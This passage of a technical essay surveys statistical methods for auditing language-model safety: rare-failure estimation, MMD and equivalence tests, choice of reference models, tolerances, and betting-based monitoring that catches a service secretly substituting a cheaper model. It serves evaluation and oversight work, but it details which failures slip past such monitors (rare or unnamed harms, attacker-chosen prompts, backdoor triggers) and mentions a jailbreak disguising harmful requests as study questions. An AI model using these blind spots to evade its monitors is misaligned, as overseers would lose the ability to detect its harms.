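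Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's errors either. It estimates the probability that the judge flags a reply, so if the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, the estimate can't fall much below 1%, however rare real failures are. The method also requires the model's weights, which an auditor with only API access doesn't have.

A low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For Llama 3.1 8B, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about 1 in 8 million, but one of its rewrites had a probability of 28%.

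They therefore also forecast the worst case over new prompts. If a share g of prompts has a harm probability above some limit, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that limit is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. With g = 1% and n = 100, the chance is 63%. Estimates of g from 30% of the rewrites predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. The forecast assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, which a determined attacker's prompts would not.

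### Rare behaviour across prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompt instead of the reply. Its method, RareTrap, needs only prompts and responses, so it works through an API. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses a small model's token embeddings to convert them into a 40-token prompt. This defines a precise distribution over prompts, but not one that resembles what users write.

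RareTrap then approaches the rare behaviour in stages. When that behaviour is a very long response, it starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses, which sets a cut-off length. It makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the response above the cut-off, until it has a new set of 1,000. Because each stage keeps a tenth of the set, it multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have produced only one or two responses of that length in 3,700.

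Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same prompt distribution for all, the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.03% for Claude to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate fell from 55% to 0.9% when a different model's embeddings were used to generate the prompts. Because the estimates depend so heavily on the prompts, Eshra and colleagues present them as controlled comparisons, not as rates that users would experience. In the four settings where they checked RareTrap against plain sampling, the averages agreed, but they don't claim that it is accurate for much smaller probabilities.

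The RareTrap experiments covered only excessive length and repetition, which waste computing power but aren't dangerous in themselves. Both have a natural scale, which RareTrap's stages require. A judge that answers only "harmful" or "safe" provides no intermediate scores, so applying RareTrap to weapons instructions would require a score for how close a safe reply came to being harmful.

### Named and unnamed failures

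Unlike a general kernel, these direct estimates all require someone to specify the failure in advance, in enough detail for a judge or a formula to detect it. If an update makes a model recommend one company's products in 2% of its replies, a harm judge will probably rate those replies harmless, but a kernel on embeddings may detect the change.

The failure has to be fairly common, though. Here is the smallest failure rate that each method detects about half the time with 10,000 outputs from each side. The kernel is the Gaussian from the earlier calculations, with s = 0.1 and M² = 0.5.

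| Method | Smallest detectable failure rate | Can detect unnamed failures |
|---|---|---|
| General kernel on embeddings | about 1% | yes |
| Counting, judge wrongly flags 1% | about 0.25% | no |
| Counting, perfect judge | about 0.05% | no |

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a named failure on a single prompt down to about 0.01%, but only with access to the model's weights. At this sample size, none of these methods can detect unnamed failures that occur well below 1% of the time, except possibly DrMMD. It did best on narrow bumps in Ribero and colleagues' benchmark and might detect some of these failures, but only if they cluster tightly.

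It makes sense to run a general kernel test and a harm count together on the same outputs. A Bonferroni correction only requires the two tests' levels to add up to 5%, so they needn't be equal. An even split would raise the number of failures the count needs from five to six. Five failures from the tested model and none from the reference have a probability of 3.125% under shuffling, so the evaluator can keep the requirement at five by giving 3.2% to the count and 1.8% to the kernel test. By the normal approximation, the kernel test then needs about 27% more outputs than it would at 5%, or roughly 11,900 instead of 9,300 at a failure rate of 1%.

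Each additional harm counted separately leaves less of the error rate for the others. If ten separate harm counts shared the 3.2%, each would need nine failures of its own kind. A single count of all named harms would still need only five, and the evaluator could sort the failures by kind afterwards. A combined-kernel test such as MMDAgg could replace the fixed split and would usually waste less of the 5%.

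Importance sampling needs its own outputs because it samples from the steered copy. If the evaluator also wants the importance sampling result to count as an alarm, they should reserve part of the 5% for it before seeing any results.

When only the general test detects a difference, the evaluator has to read the outputs with extreme witness values and work out what changed. If the change turns out to be a failure, the evaluator can describe it to a judge and estimate its rate directly from then on. That estimate should come from fresh outputs, since the evaluator wrote the description to fit the old ones.

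## Choosing the reference and the difference to accept

Suppose an evaluator compares a new version of a model with a reference and finds a small MMD. Concluding from this that the new version is safe takes five premises:

1. The reference is safe.
2. The kernel registers the harms that matter.
3. The sample is large enough to show that the true MMD is small, and not only the estimate.
4. The test prompts resemble the prompts that the model receives in use.
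5. The difference that the evaluator accepts is harmless.

The earlier inequality between harm rates and MMD turns these premises into numbers. Let w be the weights that reproduce the harm indicator from the kernel's features, and suppose that no prompt is more than r times as common in use as in the test. The new version's harm rate in use is then at most

r · (harm rate of the reference + ‖w‖ · MMD)

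For example, the bound is 1.8% if the reference is harmful 0.1% of the time, ‖w‖ is 1, the MMD is at most 0.005 and r is 3. An evaluator can't compute the bound without a value for each of these four quantities.

For a kernel on embeddings, nobody knows ‖w‖, and suitable weights may not exist. The best response is to also run a harm-indicator kernel, so that the bound covers at least the harms the judge can recognise.

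The prompts are a more serious difficulty, because almost every prompt that users send is new, and r is therefore infinite under the literal definition. Drawing the test prompts at random from real traffic solves this for ordinary use, because the average harm rate on a random sample estimates the average over all prompts. Random sampling doesn't help against attackers, who choose their prompts, or against a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger phrase sets off). Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed to detect backdoors. An evaluator can test adversarial prompts separately, but that test covers only the attacks that someone thought of.

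### When a test finds no difference

An ordinary two-sample test assumes the two distributions are equal unless the data contradict this. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) explains why a test of equality can't establish that two distributions are similar. A model may pass only because the test has low power, as model A did with 1,000 outputs. With enough data, almost any real comparison fails, because two distributions are hardly ever exactly the same. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to collect fewer outputs.

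An equivalence test reverses the usual assumption that the two distributions are the same. It assumes that the MMD between them is at least some margin θ, and concludes that they are similar only if the data contradict that. Pharmacologists use these tests to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one.

| Test | Assumption that the data can contradict | Usual result with too few outputs |
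|---|---|---|
| Equality | MMD = 0 | pass |
| Tolerance | MMD ≤ θ | pass |
| Equivalence | MMD ≥ θ | fail |

Liu and Gandy give two ways to run an equivalence test with MMD. One uses a normal approximation and has high power, but it can declare distributions equivalent too often when θ is small. The other uses the triangle inequality, which implies that the true MMD can't exceed the MMD between the two samples plus the sampling error, which the evaluator estimates by resampling. This second test controls the error rate better but has less power.

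A general kernel requires many outputs. With the Gaussian kernel from the earlier calculations, a 1% failure rate corresponds to an MMD of about 0.007. An evaluator who adds up the errors in this way would need roughly 80,000 outputs from each model to have a 50% chance of certifying that two identical models are closer than that. Counting harmful outputs with a perfect judge requires only about 300 outputs, provided that none of them is harmful.

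Liu and Gandy also suggest choosing the margin θ from the data, as the smallest difference that the test could detect with a given power. That seems wrong for a safety check, since an evaluator with few outputs would get a wide margin. The margin should be based on the harm rate that the evaluator is willing to accept.

### An earlier version as the reference

The most natural reference is the version that passed the last safety evaluation. A new version with exactly the same faults has an MMD of zero. This is tolerable if the earlier evaluation measured a harm rate, because the comparison then only has to show that the rate hasn't risen much. But the earlier evaluation covered only certain prompts and harms. If someone later discovers a jailbreak that works equally well on both versions, the MMD doesn't reveal it.

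After several updates, the evaluator also has to decide which earlier version to use as the reference. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study this problem for diagnostic software that a company keeps retraining. A regulator could compare each update with the first approved version or with the latest one. Comparing with the latest encourages improvement, but small losses can add up, a problem drug researchers call "bio-creep". By the triangle inequality, k updates that each stay within θ of the previous version can end up as far as kθ from the first. If each monthly update may raise the harm rate by half a percentage point, the rate can rise by six points in a year.

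Comparing each update with the first version caps the total rise in the harm rate at half a point. But if the fifth version halved the harm rate, the sixth could undo that improvement and still pass. An evaluator can limit the total rise and catch such a reversal by requiring each update to pass comparisons with both the first version and the previous one.

Repeated testing causes creep too. If a company submits 20 unacceptable updates and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, accuracy often deteriorated under simple policies that tested every update at a fixed error rate. It deteriorated much less often under policies that limited bad approvals over the whole sequence, and these still approved most of the beneficial updates that the simple policies approved.

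### A corpus of safe text

A curated corpus doesn't inherit the faults of an earlier model. But no model writes exactly like the corpus, so a test of equality with enough outputs would reject every model, safe or not. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) score individual texts instead. Their reference is about 40,000 ordinary prompts from three public collections, with no harmful examples. Three embedding models turn each text into vectors, and the method records how each vector lies among its nearest neighbours in the corpus. A statistical model of these measurements, fitted only to safe text, gives each text an anomaly score.

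On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive posts, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive texts, the method wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 52% for Perspective API, the best competing system. This may overstate how well the method recognises harm, because the offensive texts came from the benchmark and the safe ones from the same sources as the corpus. A method that only distinguished social media posts from instructions would also do well. On two other benchmarks, BeaverTails and XSTest, the probability that a harmful text scored higher than a safe one was only 0.58 to 0.73, depending on the statistical model; guessing would give 0.5.

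Ganguly and colleagues also tested an unsafe reference. They used a public dataset of paired replies from Anthropic, treating the replies that people preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The preferred replies contained a lot of profanity, and every method scored about 0.5. With the properly curated corpus, the same approach scored 0.98 against a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as study questions. The contrast is direct evidence for the first premise, since it shows that harm looks typical when the reference contains it.

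Unlike scoring texts one at a time, MMD can show a change in how often acceptable replies occur, but only if the reference has a realistic mix of replies.

### Retrained models and relative tests

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. The obvious reference is a model retrained from scratch without those data. Ribero and colleagues tested this reference on an image classifier that was supposed to forget ten of its training images. They tried four simple unlearning methods and retrained the classifier twice without the ten images, once with half as many training steps and once with a different batch size. Neither retrained model was trained on those images, so a useful test should accept both.

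The table shows how often each test rejected each model. The middle test uses the hockey-stick divergence, the largest value of Q(S) − γP(S) over all sets of outputs S. It is zero if no set of outputs is more than γ times as likely under Q as under P. Here γ was about 1.1, and the test also checked the divergence with P and Q swapped.

| Model | Equality (MMD) | Hockey-stick, γ ≈ 1.1 | Relative (MMD) |
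|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the remaining data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruned | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selected weights dampened | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Trained on random labels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, half the steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, different batch size | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The equality test rejected every model, including both valid retrainings. These rejections were correct, since the distributions did differ, but equality with one particular retrained model was the wrong thing to test. Adding a small tolerance didn't fix this, because the test still always rejected the model retrained with half the steps and usually accepted the pruned one.

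The relative test compares the unlearned model with both the retrained model and the original. It assumes that the unlearned model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original, and rejects this if the data show otherwise. It accepted both valid retrainings and rejected three of the four unlearning methods. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of those methods, so these results can't be used to rank them. Passing is weak evidence of forgetting, because a badly damaged model could be far from both references but slightly closer to the retrained one. Too small a sample also makes a pass more likely.

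They suggest that a better test might check whether the unlearned model matches at least one of the models that valid retraining could produce. Nobody has yet built a practical test for that.

An evaluator might similarly ask whether a new version is closer to a safe reference or to a jailbroken copy. This comparison can detect large changes but not rare failures. Suppose the safe reference has distribution P and the jailbroken copy produces only failures, with distribution F. If the new version draws from F at rate ε and from P otherwise, its MMD is ε · MMD(P, F) from the safe reference and (1 − ε) · MMD(P, F) from the jailbroken copy. It is therefore closer to the safe reference whenever it fails less than half the time.

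A better second reference would be a mixture of safe and jailbroken replies whose failure rate is twice the highest acceptable rate. If 2% of the mixture are failures, the new version is closer to the safe reference than to the mixture only when it fails less than 1% of the time. The evaluator still needs enough outputs to detect a difference that small.

### How large a tolerance

If a distance doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, a tolerance set on it can allow a lot of harm. With the same-category kernel, a tolerance wide enough to accept model B's harmless shift would also accept a model with about 54% refusals, 34% safe help and 12% harmful help, because that model is as far from the reference as model B is.

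One answer to this objection is to measure the distance between harm scores instead of between replies. Richter and colleagues do this with toxicity scores from Perspective API, which range from 0 to 1. They use a set of small neural networks with outputs between −1/2 and 1/2, and define the distance as the largest gap that any network in the set gives between its average output under the reference and under the new version. MMD is defined the same way, but with weighted sums of the kernel's features in place of networks. The network that gives the largest gap corresponds to MMD's witness function.

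The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and trains φ only on earlier prompts. For each new prompt, both models reply, and the test multiplies the stake by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(θ)

where b is the toxicity score of the reference's reply, b′ is the score of the new version's reply, and θ is the tolerance. If the true distance is at most θ, the top line averages at most 1 + θ, which is never more than exp(θ), so the stake doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the probability of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The test reports a difference when it does. If the bets increase the stake by 2% per prompt, this takes about 150 prompts.

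Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe replies and saved ten checkpoints of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a difference almost 80% of the time even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. When both sets of replies came from the same unaltered model, it detected a difference less than 5% of the time.

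To choose a tolerance, they measured the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7, and got 0.0038. At the other extreme, they used the distance from Llama 3 to a version trained to refuse less, which was 0.076. They then tested five versions fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. With small tolerances the test detected all five every time, and detection fell as the tolerance approached each version's actual distance. The version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic of all, including the one trained to refuse less.

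Because φ stays between −1/2 and 1/2, changing a share s of the replies can't move the distance by more than s, however toxic they become. With a tolerance of 0.0038, a model therefore passes even if 3 replies in 1,000 have become extremely toxic. With a tolerance of 0.076, it passes even if 76 in 1,000 have, which is far too many for most purposes.

Developers already accept the variation that sampling settings cause, which is the argument for basing the tolerance on it. But their acceptance shows only that a difference of that size is ordinary. A higher temperature might itself make replies more toxic, and the tolerance would then allow that much extra toxicity from any other source.

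The method can also give very different tolerances for similar models. In a translation audit, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance between replies to a plain prompt and replies to a prompt with worked examples. The tolerance was 0.0072 for Llama 3 8B and 0.0604 for Llama 3 70B. Their distance estimates for the fine-tuned checkpoints kept rising as they trained the network on more data, so the tolerance depends partly on the amount of data. It seems better to start from an acceptable number of harmful replies, even if that number is partly a matter of judgment.

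### Alarms for improvements

MMD is symmetric, so a test based on it can flag a safer model as well as a more harmful one. The distance Richter and colleagues use is also symmetric. When they compared Llama 3 8B with Aya 23 8B, a model built for many languages, the average translation score rose from 0.17 to 0.30, and the test detected a difference in nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

This is acceptable if an alarm only leads someone to read the outputs, but if it blocks a release, the rule penalises developers for making a model safer. Feng and colleagues use one-sided limits instead. They accept an update if no measure gets worse by more than a fixed margin and at least one gets better. A safety evaluator might allow the harm rate to rise by up to 0.1 percentage points and the refusal rate on harmless requests by up to 2 points. These limits work only for properties that someone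 has named and can measure.

The evaluator could instead use the hockey-stick divergence in one direction only, requiring, for example, that no kind of output be more than 1.3 times as common in the new version as in the reference. Model B gives safe help 1.25 times as often as the reference, so it passes. Model A gives harmful help, which the reference never gives, so it fails whatever the multiple. A proportional limit separates these two models correctly, which no tolerance on the same-category MMD can do.

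It would also reject a model that gives a new kind of harmless reply, however rarely. The divergence is also hard to estimate without fixed categories. Ribero and colleagues found that their hockey-stick tests had less power than DrMMD on the particle physics benchmark, and they don't recommend these tests for general two-sample testing.

### Repeated monitoring

A provider can change a deployed model at any time, so one test isn't enough. If an auditor runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every week on fresh outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Adding outputs to the same sample and retesting causes fewer false alarms, but is still unreliable. In a simulation in *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026), a standard test repeated after every ten observations gave a false alarm in 32% of runs. Betting tests avoid this because their 5% limit on false alarms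 applies to the whole run, however often the auditor looks.

Bortolato used such a test to audit a simulated model service with real model replies. The service claimed to run an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 1.5B but sent some requests to a cheaper substitute. The prompts asked for random digits, a number from 1 to 100, a colour or coin flips. For each prompt, the auditor got one reply from the service and eight from a local copy of the claimed model, and scored all nine with a function learned from earlier replies. The basic bet multiplies the stake by nine times the service reply's share of the total score. If the service is honest, its reply is one of nine equivalent replies, so the multiplier averages 1.

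At most 5.3% of runs gave a false alarm when the local replies came from the same prompt as the service's reply, but every run did when they came from a random prompt. The score soon reflected differences between prompts, such as "blue" being an unusual reply to a request for coin flips, so the stake grew even though the two models were identical. A monitor based on MMD needs the within-prompt factor for the same reason, so the auditor has to run the reference on this week's prompts instead of comparing this week's traffic with last month's.

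The test worked quickly when substitution was common. When 30% of all requests, or half of the colour and number requests, went to a substitute, the test raised an alarm after 36 to 218 queries using scores learned during the audit. Choosing prompts that had already produced successful bets, rather than choosing at random, cut the number of queries by up to 61%.

A score fitted in advance to recognise a particular substitute raised an alarm after only 23 to 50 queries. When the service instead made the claimed model's most frequent replies more frequent, as a lower temperature would, that score never raised an alarm, while the learned scores raised one after 78 to 130 queries. Splitting the stake between a learned score and the fitted one took 95 queries in this case. In the other cases, it took at most 16 more queries than the faster of the two scores.

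A safety monitor could split its stake in the same way, with half on a judge's harm scores and half on a general witness function. Either half can trigger the alarm alone once it has grown to 40 times its starting value, instead of 20, so covering both delays the alarm modestly. The auditor has to build the witness function from earlier outputs and scale it to stay between −1/2 and 1/2.

A monitor that runs for long enough also needs a tolerance. Bortolato shows that a small, persistent error δ per observation, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real replies and the reference's, can eventually cause an alarm, though not much before ln(20)/δ observations. If a hardware change produces a δ of 0.0001, the alarm could come after about 30,000 replies, which a popular service might produce within minutes. Richter and colleagues divide each bet by exp(θ), which prevents such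 alarms as long as the difference stays within the tolerance.

A monitor that raises no alarm is not evidence that the models match, as Bortolato also points out, so the auditor still needs an equivalence test or a harm count on a fixed-size sample.
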